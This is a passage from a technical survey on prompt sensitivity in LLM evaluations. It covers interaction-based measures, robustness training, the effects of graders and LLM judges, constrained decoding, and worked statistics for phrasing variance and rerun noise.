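Some of the effect seems to depend on particular words or characters. Swapping in synonyms lowered MMLU scores more than changing the grammar did, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score halved when "term" replaced "word". *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) provides a clearer case by varying the delimiter character in the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, one model scored 65.0% with "?" as the delimiter and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the 29 others. The result does not show why "?" lowered the score. Its usual meaning may have misled the model, or the model may have handled it poorly because "?" is rarely a delimiter in training text.

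### Changes that never reach the answer

Counting changed answers misses any shift too small to change an answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured these shifts in 50 open models using interactions. An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. Their example is "green hand", an idiom that means "beginner" only when both words are present.

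To find the interactions in a multiple-choice item, they hide every possible combination of words in the question and options, and each time record the log-odds of the correct answer, written *v*. For a pair of words, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If *v* is 0 with neither word, 0.1 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 1.5 with both, the interaction is 1.2. Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting. The model's log-odds for the full item equals the sum of the interactions for all the groups plus *v* with every word hidden. A small share of the groups accounts for most of that total.

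The researchers then change the prompt around the item and repeat the calculation. In one example, the item asks which animal does not lay eggs, and the model correctly answers "dogs". When "Answers" in the prompt becomes "ANSWERS", the model switches to "chickens". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which matters for answering correctly, falls from 0.52 to −0.06.

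For each important interaction, the size of the change is

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

where *I* and *I′* are its values under the two prompts. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction disappears or reverses. In the example, it is about 0.03 for "lay" and "eggs" and 2 for the group of four words. The average over interactions, items and pairs of prompts is the model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is a large change, equivalent to an interaction shrinking to less than a quarter of its size.

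Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. This fits the near-tie account, in which the calculation shifts all the time but the answer changes only if the margin is small. IPS can therefore distinguish between two models that give equally consistent answers if one model's calculations are much less stable. IPS and answer consistency generally agree, since models with a high IPS also gave the same answer less often.

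The extra instability may not matter if it never changes an answer. IPS may also exaggerate it, because the formula measures relative change. An interaction that falls from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 1.67, although even at 0.11 it contributed little to the answer. In their main tests, Qin and colleagues changed only formatting, such as letter case and separators, but a smaller test with paraphrased and reordered instructions showed the same overall pattern.

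They also found four conditions associated with a lower IPS: further training to follow instructions, larger size, worked examples in the prompt, and a design that uses the whole network for every token rather than a few selected parts. The evidence is strongest for worked examples, because the researchers tested the same models with and without them. For most models, the first example made the biggest difference. All four conditions mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words stayed unstable.

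### Training models to tolerate rewording

If unfamiliar wording causes the problem, training on many wordings should help. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others with different kinds of tasks, using several handwritten templates for each. The templates differ in structure as well as wording. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

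Training on several templates per dataset instead of one raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 in Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models gained less, and in Llama3.1-8B several of the methods lowered the worst score. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance across all methods.

More elaborate methods try to reduce the difference between wordings directly. One adds a penalty during training if the model's output probabilities differ between two versions of an item. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) reports that in the original experiments this training recovered up to 59% of the accuracy lost to rewording on recognising what a user wants, and up to 69% on picking out the details of the request. When Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated the method, it made the Llama models' probabilities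 more alike on the kinds of task used in training, but not on new ones. Seleznyov and colleagues found that training on varied formats significantly narrowed the spread across formats in only one of eight models, and that adding the penalty made the spread wider than training on varied formats alone.

Conflicts during training may partly explain why a model answers equivalent instructions differently. Training raises or lowers a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the correct answer more probable. For 57–64% of the parameters, at least two templates for the same items pushed the adjustment in opposite directions. The model was learning partly separate responses to each template, and averaging the adjustments cancelled some of the learning.

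Sadrieh (2026) tried to remove this conflict in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. For each parameter, the new method finds the direction with the most support across templates and averages only the adjustments that agree with it. This roughly halved the variance of an item's score across templates in the two small models. It did not have the same advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh also inspected six especially unstable items. The new method made the answers to four of them identical under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

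The thesis also measured how far a template's effect depends on the item, by comparing the gap between the best and worst template for each item with the gap for the whole dataset. On average, the dataset-level gap was 54% smaller than the item-level gap, because different items had different best templates. A single better template would therefore not fix most of the instability. HellaSwag was an exception, since a few of its templates were bad for nearly every item. After all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34–57% of average performance, depending on the model.

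### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

Larger models are often, but not always, less sensitive to instruction wording. Sun and colleagues found that the performance loss from new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In Sadrieh's thesis, the 8-billion-parameter models had much lower item-level variance than the small ones, but the gap between the best and worst templates narrowed only in the Llama family. Sadrieh also cites Cao and colleagues, who found a slightly higher standard deviation across prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133).

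The clearest improvement is in tests of format. Seleznyov and colleagues used ten of their tasks to compare two small open models with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were then among the leading models. They also prompted the two large models in several formats and took the most common answer.

| Model | Average spread across formats | With a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 points | Not tested |
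| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

On some individual tasks, the spread for the large models still reached 8 to 10 points. The large models also differ from the small ones in both size and training, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A model whose scores stay steady across formats on classification tasks may still be sensitive to wording. Claude Opus 4.8, which is much newer than any model in the table, still lost first place in the word-count experiments when the instruction was reworded.

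## How grading rules enlarge or hide the effect

A score can also fall even when the model's answer is as good as before. New wording often changes the form of an answer, for example from a single letter to a full sentence, and many graders accept only some forms. Other graders have rules so loose that they miss real failures. The measured effect of wording therefore depends partly on the grader.

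### One correct answer, four graders

The correct answer to the anatomy item about the body's ability to maintain its normal state is (D) homeostasis. Suppose a model replies "D" under one instruction and "The term is homeostasis, so I choose option D" under another. Both replies are correct, but common types of grader differ in how they treat the second.

| Grader | Method | Mark for the full sentence |
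|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compare the whole reply with "D" | 0 |
| Pattern extraction | Search the reply for a set pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter | 0 with this pattern, 1 with a pattern that accepts "option D" |
| Log-likelihood scoring | Compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token, without using the reply | 1 only if D is the most probable of the four letters |
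| Model as judge | Have another model compare the reply with the reference answer | 1, unless the judge makes a mistake |

Simple matching often fails. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) read models' written replies to survey questions and labelled by hand which option each reply chose. String matching identified the chosen option in 55% of the replies, while a model trained on 1,000 replies identified it in 99%. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), an LLM judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact match had rejected, for every type of answer except dates. Some of those answers may have been wrong, since the judge was more lenient than people when the answer was someone's job.

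Pattern extraction also needs a rule for replies that contain no recognisable answer. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) compare two Japanese evaluation programs. One marks such replies wrong, and the other assigns them an arbitrary label. The researchers took the second approach, using a fixed default label for each task. On three English tasks, the model MPT-ja-7B then got exactly the scores they list for a model that can infer nothing, including 69.1% on judging whether sentences are grammatical. If none of a model's replies contain a recognisable answer, this rule gives it the same score under every instruction, so its variance across phrasings is zero.

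### Reading probabilities instead of the reply

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that log-likelihood scoring suited older models, which followed instructions poorly and so wrote replies that were hard to interpret. Models trained as assistants often begin with "Sure" or a full sentence, and the grader then reads the probabilities of the answer letters at a point where the model is not about to write one.

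Wang and colleagues compared grading by the most probable answer letter with grading by the written answer on MMLU. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two answers differed on 51.4% of items. Its accuracy was 34.9% when graded by probabilities and 41.0% when graded by written answers. For Mixtral-8x7b, the answers differed on 9.0% of items, and accuracy was almost the same under both methods.

The instruction can also change the letter probabilities more than it changes the written answers. One instruction for the survey questions included the sample answer "Answer: C". With that instruction, C was Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction to start with a single letter. The model's written choices were more evenly distributed.

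*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question, so its most probable first token was "A". The five numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion. The scoring method rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which produces an ordinary-looking forecast.

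Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. They became somewhat informative when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. As a simple check, Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model may be about to write something other than a permitted answer.

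### Seven models under twelve templates

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from grading. It covered four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of its six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

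GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce 12 templates, with one shared set for the multiple-choice tests and a separate set for each of the other benchmarks. The multiple-choice templates differ in wording, in whether the options are lettered or numbered, and in how the model should state its choice. The researchers graded these tests once by log-likelihood scoring and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and told it to look only at the final answer.

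On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. Under the judge, it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can be at most about 2.5 points apart.)

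The researchers compared model rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood or rule-based grader | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
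| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No such grader | – | 0.81 |

For the multiple-choice tests, only the first two columns compare the same four open models. The last column also includes commercial models, and its figures are higher partly because those models are easy to tell apart from the open ones. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the commercial models averaged 94–96% and the open models 83–90%. On GPQA Diamond, using the judge raised the correlation among the open models from 0.15 to 0.50, but their ranking still changed a lot.

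The rule-based grader for MATH extracts the final answer, simplifies it and tests whether it is mathematically equal to the reference. It was as stable as the judge, so a program can grade reliably if it recognises equivalent answers. The NarrativeQA grader counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference is "50 years". MATH was also an easier test of stability because its templates barely differ in wording. They add short labels such as "Problem" or "Solution", and four of the 12 repeat the text of another template with different worked examples.

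The judge also reduced variance for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. It lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. On ARC-Challenge, replacing the judge with GPT-4o mini made little difference except for Gemini, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was.

### Flaw or artifact

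The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is "largely an artifact" of the evaluation method. This is convincing for the large swings under log-likelihood scoring, but switching graders also changed what was graded. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns before it writes anything, whereas the judge marks a complete reply, which may include reasoning.

Some templates also worked poorly with log-likelihood scoring. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates require a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with a word, so the probabilities of the answer letters at that point may reveal little about its choice. An evaluator could avoid this problem without a judge by using templates that put the letter first or by supplying the words that come before the letter.

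Log-likelihood scoring is not always less stable than grading written answers. It gave steadier scores in the formatting experiments by Seleznyov and colleagues. NarrativeQA provides a cleaner comparison because both graders marked written replies. Switching to the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 (the paper's text says 0.40) to 0.87, so grading does account for some of the instability.

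The researchers also checked the judge's verdicts against people's. For each benchmark, three students each marked one model's replies to 50 questions, under all 12 templates, as right or wrong. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, though less so on NarrativeQA.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
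| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six combined | 73% |

The paper takes these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But human markers judged the model right under at least one template and wrong under another on 27% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Rigid grading cannot explain these changes. Average scores stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Like the spread across formats, these percentages depend on how many templates the researchers tried.

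Other studies with more flexible grading also find that scores are sensitive to the prompt. *Promptception* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. It used a pattern to extract the chosen letter, and GPT-4o mini when the pattern failed. Scores still varied with the prompt, more for commercial models than for open ones. *ReliableEval* (2025) reports substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

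A judge that grades only meaning can also hide a failure that matters. If a hospital's software is built to read a single letter and the model returns a sentence, the software may reject a correct answer. An evaluator should count the sentence as an error when testing the model for this use, but not when testing whether it understands anatomy.

One solution is to report both scores. *M3-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, requires the right meaning and the right format in its main results, then repeats the analysis grading only meaning. Even under this more lenient rule, changes to the inputs affected 26–30% of the questions that its two Qwen models had passed.

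### Forcing the right format

Constrained decoding prevents format errors as the model writes. The evaluator specifies the permitted answers with a pattern, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break the pattern. If the pattern allows only 0, 1 or 2, the model has to output one of those digits.

Sakai and colleagues compared constrained decoding with free decoding, in which the model can write any token. They tested 15 models on five Japanese tasks and 12 of them on the five matching English tasks, with 8 to 18 templates per task. Without further training on the task, constrained decoding generally gave higher scores. After such training, free decoding was generally better, though often by less than a point. The table shows some of the largest differences on the English tasks.

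| Model and task | Trained on the task | Free decoding | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat, CommonsenseQA | No | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, MNLI | No | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| LLM-jp-13B, CommonsenseQA | Yes | 65.8% | 45.6% |
| LLM-jp-13B, MNLI | Yes | 70.5% | 60.3% |
| MPT-ja-7B, SQuAD (exact match) | Yes | 0.0% | 73.3% |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with multiple-choice questions. On SQuAD with free decoding, none of MPT-ja-7B's answers matched the reference exactly, but their average word overlap with it was 49%, which shows how much format can matter.

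The researchers also trained four models on a single template and tested them on the others. On two Japanese tasks, accuracy depended heavily on whether the template asked for letters or numbers. Constrained decoding made the scores steadier for some models and tasks, which suggests the models could often do the task but did not follow the new format.

Constrained decoding can also lower scores, as it did for LLM-jp-13B. If the answer is one character and the software picks the most probable permitted token, the calculation is the same as log-likelihood scoring. It therefore has the same weakness of selecting one of the options even if the model assigned all of them very low probabilities.

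### The judge's own instruction

An LLM judge is also given an instruction, so its verdicts can change with wording too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes rewording the task instruction, which tests the model, from rewording the judge's instruction, which tests the grading method.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the second effect in 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. The researchers also gave each judge the same prompt twice, so they could subtract the disagreement that occurs without rewording. Claude Haiku, for example, always gave the same verdict when the factuality prompt was repeated, but only 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, a difference of 4.4 points.

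| Judge's task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges that often gave different ratings to an identical prompt. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. They acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions were equivalent.

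Bellibatlu and colleagues present their results as a response to *Flaw or Artifact?*, since a judge that removes one source of sensitivity may add another. But their judges had no reference answer, unlike those in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Checking a reply against a given answer is usually easier than deciding whether a statement is true, so wording probably matters less for the judges in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

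*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that changing the format, range or sign of the rating scale in the judge's prompt also shifts judges' ratings, and that more reasoning reduces this shift only slightly. An evaluator can use the same judge prompt for every task instruction so that differences in the judge's wording don't add to the spread. However, a different judge prompt might have shifted all the scores.

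A judge's verdicts can also be stable because the judge responds too little to its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the replies the same. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the Gemma condition and 32.2% in the LLaMA condition. A model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them only informally, so some may have been faulty. A judge that ignores its criterion can make a model's scores look steady across instructions even when the answers get better or worse.

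## Calculating the variance for one task and for one model

Calculating phrasing variance takes little arithmetic, but the scores must come from runs that differ only in the instruction. The evaluator must also estimate how much the scores would vary if the wording stayed the same.

### The calculation

1. Fix the model version, the items, the grader and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token.
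2. Have the model answer every item under every instruction, and mark the answers.
3. For each instruction, average the marks over the items to get *S(t, i)*.
4. For each task, calculate the variance of these scores over the instructions.
5. Average the variances over the tasks.

With *k* instructions and *T* tasks, the last two steps are

$$V(t) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S(t,i)-\bar{S}(t)\right)^2 \qquad \bar{V} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(t)$$

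*V(t)* is the phrasing variance for one task, and its average over the tasks is a single figure for the model.

Every instruction needs to be tested on the same items, because otherwise one instruction could score higher just by getting easier questions. The variance across instructions depends on the grader as well as the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the variance across templates fell substantially when a language model did the grading.

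Temperature, the main decoding setting, controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the most probable token. Evaluators often use 0 to make scores repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes what the evaluator is measuring. When a right and a wrong answer are almost equally probable, a small shift in the probabilities can change the mark from 1 to 0 at temperature 0, but it barely changes the expected mark at temperature 1.

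Changing the temperature can also shift the average score. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1. The expected score is then 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The most useful temperature for testing is the one at which people will use the model.

### Why the formula divides by k − 1

Dividing by the number of scores, as in the earlier example of 60, 70 and 80, gives the variance of those scores alone. An evaluator usually wants to know about all the equivalent instructions someone might write, and the *k* instructions are a sample of them. The true average over all those instructions is unknown, so the formula uses the sample average. The sampled scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one, which makes the squared distances too small. Dividing by *k* − 1 instead of *k* corrects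 for this.

Suppose half of all equivalent instructions give a model a score of 0.50 and the other half give it 0.70. The true average is 0.60 and the true variance is 0.01. An evaluator who picks two instructions at random gets two equal scores half the time, and their squared distances from their average add up to 0. Otherwise the scores are 0.50 and 0.70, and the squared distances add up to 0.02. The sum is 0.01 on average. Dividing it by 2 gives 0.005, half the true variance, while dividing by 1 gives the correct 0.01.

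With five instructions, dividing by five instead of four would give 80% of the true variance on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) leaves out this correction when calculating variance over items, because it makes the estimate less precise. With hundreds of items, the correction hardly changes the result. Dividing by *k*, the number of instructions, makes sense if the evaluator cares only about those instructions, for example because a product will use no others.

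### Three tasks and their average

In this invented example, a model answers 50 items in each of three tasks under five instructions.

| Task | Scores under the five instructions | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.64, 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.0010 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.80, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0250 | 0.158 |
| C | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

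On task B, the scores differ from their mean by 0.20, −0.20, 0.10, −0.10 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.0250.

The model's average phrasing variance is (0.0010 + 0.0250 + 0.0002) / 3, or about 0.0087, and Task B accounts for 95% of it. The square root of the average is about 9 percentage points, which is far from the standard deviation on any of the tasks (16 points on B and no more than about 3 on the others). A model with a variance of 0.0087 on every task would have the same average, but it would be moderately sensitive to wording on all three tasks instead of very sensitive on one. Evaluators should therefore publish each task's variance along with the average.

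Calculating one variance from all 15 scores would also be a mistake. The result is 0.0289, more than three times the average, mainly because task C is harder than the other two. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on protecting other people's personal information, shows how differences in difficulty can mix with the effect of phrasing. Its models' accuracies across combinations of question and phrasing had standard deviations of 0.106 to 0.218 with Qwen as the judge. The paper suggests that these figures reflect some questions being easier than others regardless of phrasing. Calculating the variance within each task excludes differences in difficulty between tasks, which belong to the between-task variance.

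### The noise floor

Scores can differ even if the wording has no effect, because a model that picks tokens partly by chance may get an item right once and wrong the next time. For a first estimate of this rerun noise, suppose every answer is a fresh draw with a 60% chance of being correct. The variance of a score over 50 items is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} = 0.0048$$

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. The square root is about 0.069, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 7 points.

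Task A's variance of 0.0010 is well below this level, so its scores give no evidence that wording matters. Task B's variance is about five times this level. Chance alone would spread five scores this widely only about once in 3,000 tries, so wording almost certainly affects scores on this task.

For Task C, at 30% accuracy, the formula gives a variance of 0.0042, which is 21 times the variance in the table. If every answer were an independent random draw, five scores would be this close together less than 1% of the time. The model probably gives the same answer to most items every time.

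That is why the formula gives an upper bound on rerun noise and not an estimate of it. Items differ in difficulty, and an item that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds no noise. If *p_d* is the chance of a correct answer on item *d*, the variance of the score from one run to the next is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n}p_d(1-p_d) = \frac{p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_d)}{n}$$

Var(*p_d*) is the variance of these chances over the items. Because this variance cannot be negative, the noise is at most *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and it equals that only if all the items are equally hard for the model.

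Suppose that on task A the model always gets 25 items right, always gets 15 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 10. Its expected score is still 60%, but only the last 10 items add noise, so the variance from rerun noise is 10 × 0.25 / 2,500, or 0.0010. This is only a fifth of the upper bound, but it would account for all of task A's variance.

Real benchmarks can be just as lopsided. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. For this fixed set of problems, the simple formula typically made error bars 1.96 times too wide, so it overstated the variance almost fourfold. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would bring the noise closer to the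 upper bound.

The amount of noise also depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of its guide to statistics for AI evaluation, describes two BIG-bench Hard tasks on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. In one task, models solve word problems about small tables, and in the other, they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on logic questions. The simple formula would give the same noise for both tasks if they had equal numbers of items.

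A better estimate comes from running the same instruction more than once. If the model answers each item *R* times and gets item *d* right in a share *p̂_d* of the runs, the estimated variance of a single run's score is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat{p}_d(1-\hat{p}_d)$$

With two runs, an item adds 0.5 to the sum only if its mark changed. Suppose the evaluator reruns one instruction on tasks A and B, and the marks change on 4 items in A and 6 in B. The estimated noise is 4 × 0.5 / 2,500 = 0.0008 for A and 0.0012 for B. Subtracting this noise from each task's variance leaves 0.0002 for A and 0.0238 for B as estimates of the effect of wording. If the result is negative, the scores show no effect of wording beyond chance.

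Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs. Rerunning several instructions is best, because the model may be less certain with some than with others.

The evaluator should compare the runs item by item, not just by total score. Wang demonstrates this with simulated data in which a model answers 100 items by coin flip in each of five runs. Estimating the noise from the five total scores is valid, but that estimate has about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate, so its typical error is about 22 times as large.

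Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee zero noise. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated requests gave different outputs even when the model always picked the most probable token. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature 0.

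Adding items lowers the noise, and with 500 items per task the upper bound for A would be 0.00048. But as Messing points out, more items don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompt. Averaging over more instructions reduces that uncertainty. When the answer is a single letter, Miller also suggests using the probability of the correct letter as the mark to avoid rerun noise. This works only if the prompt makes the model begin its reply with the letter.

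### Other ways to summarize the scores

The variance of a set of scores doesn't show how high the scores are, and it is in squared units. Researchers have proposed several other summaries. The table applies them to tasks A and B, which have the same mean but very different variances.

| Summary | Formula | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Square root of *V(t)* | 0.032 | 0.158 |
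| Range | Highest score − lowest score | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Maximum performance (MaxP) | Highest score | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average performance (AvgP) | Mean score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Saturation | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | MaxP × saturation | 0.614 | 0.640 |
| Sharpe score with α = 1 | Mean / (α × standard deviation + 1) | 0.582 | 0.518 |

The standard deviation is the easiest measure of variation to read next to a score. The range, which Sclar and colleagues call the spread, is useful for judging how far apart two published results could be. It depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and it tends to grow with the number of instructions. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages about 2.3 standard deviations with five instructions and about 5 with 100.

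Mizrahi and colleagues proposed MaxP, AvgP and CPS for different users. MaxP is for a developer building one application, who can choose the template that suits the model best. AvgP is for a company presenting a new model, whose users will phrase their requests in many ways. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest MaxP of the 16 open models, 0.74, but their AvgPs were only 0.17 and 0.15. A developer could use either model well on this task, but a user with an ordinary instruction would usually get poor results.

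MaxP tends to be too high because taking the maximum favors lucky scores. If every answer independently had a 60% chance of being correct, the highest of five scores over 50 items would average about 0.68, and the highest of 100 scores about 0.77, even though the instructions did not differ in quality. Task A's MaxP of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that its fourth instruction is better than the others. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning instruction on new items.

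The top-ranked prompt can change with the items drawn from a benchmark. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, using three small open models and five random draws of items. With either 50 or 200 items per draw, no prompt came first in more than three of the five draws for any model on either benchmark. The prompts differed in reasoning advice and output rules as well as wording, so instructions that differed only in wording would probably be even harder to rank.

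Du and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by its average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies between draws. The benefit is uncertain. In nine comparisons on GSM8K, this method raised accuracy on new draws in three, lowered it in two and made no difference in four.

AvgP is less affected by luck and can be estimated with little compute. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each item, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. However, this method doesn't give the phrasing variance. Each run mixes good and bad instructions, whose effects largely cancel out, so the 20 scores are much closer together than the scores of 20 individual instructions would be.

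CPS multiplies the best score by the saturation, which measures how close the average is to the best score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for choosing a model for a range of applications, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. But a higher CPS does not always mean a steadier model. If tasks A and B were two models' results on the same task, CPS would favor B, whose scores fall as low as 0.40. The reason is that MaxP enters the formula twice:

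$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP} \times (1 - \text{MaxP} + \text{AvgP})$$

For a fixed average, CPS rises with MaxP until MaxP reaches (1 + AvgP)/2, and then falls. With an average of 0.60, CPS peaks when MaxP is 0.80, as it is for task B. A model that scored 0.60 under every instruction would have a lower CPS, 0.60. For a chatbot whose users write their own requests, AvgP and the lowest score would be more informative than CPS.

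### The Sharpe score

Sakai and colleagues wanted a single number that falls as scores become less steady. They adapted the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an investment's return with its risk. The ratio takes the average return, subtracts what a risk-free investment would have earned, and divides by the standard deviation of the returns. In the version for language models, the return becomes the mean score and the risk-free return becomes the score from guessing:

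$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{R_p-R_f}{\sigma_p} \qquad \text{Sharpe score} = \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sigma+1}$$

On the left, *R_p* is the investment's return, *R_f* is the risk-free return, and *σ_p* is the standard deviation of the returns. On the right, *μ* is the mean score over the templates and *σ* is the standard deviation of those scores. The added 1 prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. The evaluator chooses α to set the size of the penalty. At α = 0, the Sharpe score is the mean.

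Sakai and colleagues left out the guessing score because it is the same for every model on a task, but subtracting it can change which model comes first. Suppose one model has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while another has 0.56 and 0.02. With α = 1, the second model is ahead by 0.549 to 0.545. If guessing earns 0.50 and the evaluator subtracts it from both means, the first model is ahead by 0.091 to 0.059.

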